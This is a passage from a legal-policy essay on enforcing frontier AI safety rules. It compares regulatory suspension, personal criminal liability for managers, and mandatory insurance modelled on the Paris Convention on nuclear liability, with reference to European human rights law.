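**Suspension.** A regulator can suspend an activity as soon as a developer breaks a safety rule, while the company still has plenty to lose. A company with a revenue run rate of $47 billion would lose about $129 million in revenue from one day without sales, which is 129 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Suspension also reduces the danger directly, as taking away a bad driver's licence is meant to do. But it may not always work, since the family in *Smiljanić* said that the businessman kept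 driving even after a court had taken away his licence.

The threat of suspension must also be credible, which is easier to achieve for a training run or an unreleased model than for a model that hospitals and businesses already rely on. A suspension would interfere with the company's property, but Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention allows states to control the use of property in the general interest if the interference is proportionate. The suspension should therefore end when the company has corrected the fault.

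**Personal liability.** Prison is a threat to a manager whether or not the company can pay its debts. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United Kingdom made it a crime for senior managers to cause a bank to fail through reckless decisions, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The 20 years in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be much harsher, and longer than any sentence imposed after the explosion at Gërdec.

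Article 7 of the Convention prohibits punishment without law, so the offence would also have to be clear enough for people to work out what conduct could make them criminally liable. A European state that copied the bill would need to be careful, because the bill defines the banned systems by their capabilities, which developers may not know before training. It would be safer to punish people for deliberately starting a prohibited training run, hiding test results or ignoring an order to stop.

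Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. At Gërdec, a panel of military experts could not establish which authority was meant to check that the safety measures were followed. In a large AI company, prosecutors might find it easiest to charge the engineer who started a test, even if senior managers had refused to pay for its safeguards. A law could require each developer to name a senior manager responsible for safety, with the authority to stop the work. But if honest mistakes were crimes, employees would be less willing to report them, so criminal liability is best kept for reckless or dishonest conduct. *Sinim* requires a criminal investigation for the same kinds of conduct.

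Even prison sentences cannot increase in proportion to the number of deaths. A manager who could receive twelve years for an accident that kills 26 people cannot receive a thousand times as much for one that kills 26,000. Prison also may not deter a manager at all if he or she sincerely believes the accident will never happen.

Many European states already require insurance for nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault. Since 2022, the treaty has normally required operators to have insurance or other financial security for at least 700 million euros. A similar rule for AI would ensure that victims received some money if the developer went bankrupt.

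Insurance could also make dangerous conduct expensive before an accident. An insurer might charge a higher premium to a company that tests its models on a network connected to the internet, or refuse to insure it until it disconnects them. If no company could train a frontier model without insurance, that refusal would have much the same effect as refusing a licence. The state would then have to supervise the insurers' decisions, for the same reasons it should supervise private auditors.

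Insurers would find frontier AI difficult to price, because it has no long record of accidents and one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. They could cover only a limited amount, and a large nuclear accident can cost many times the 700 million euros in the Paris Convention. The state could cover some of the remaining loss and charge developers according to the risks they take. Free cover would weaken deterrence, because developers would keep the profits while taxpayers paid for the worst accidents.
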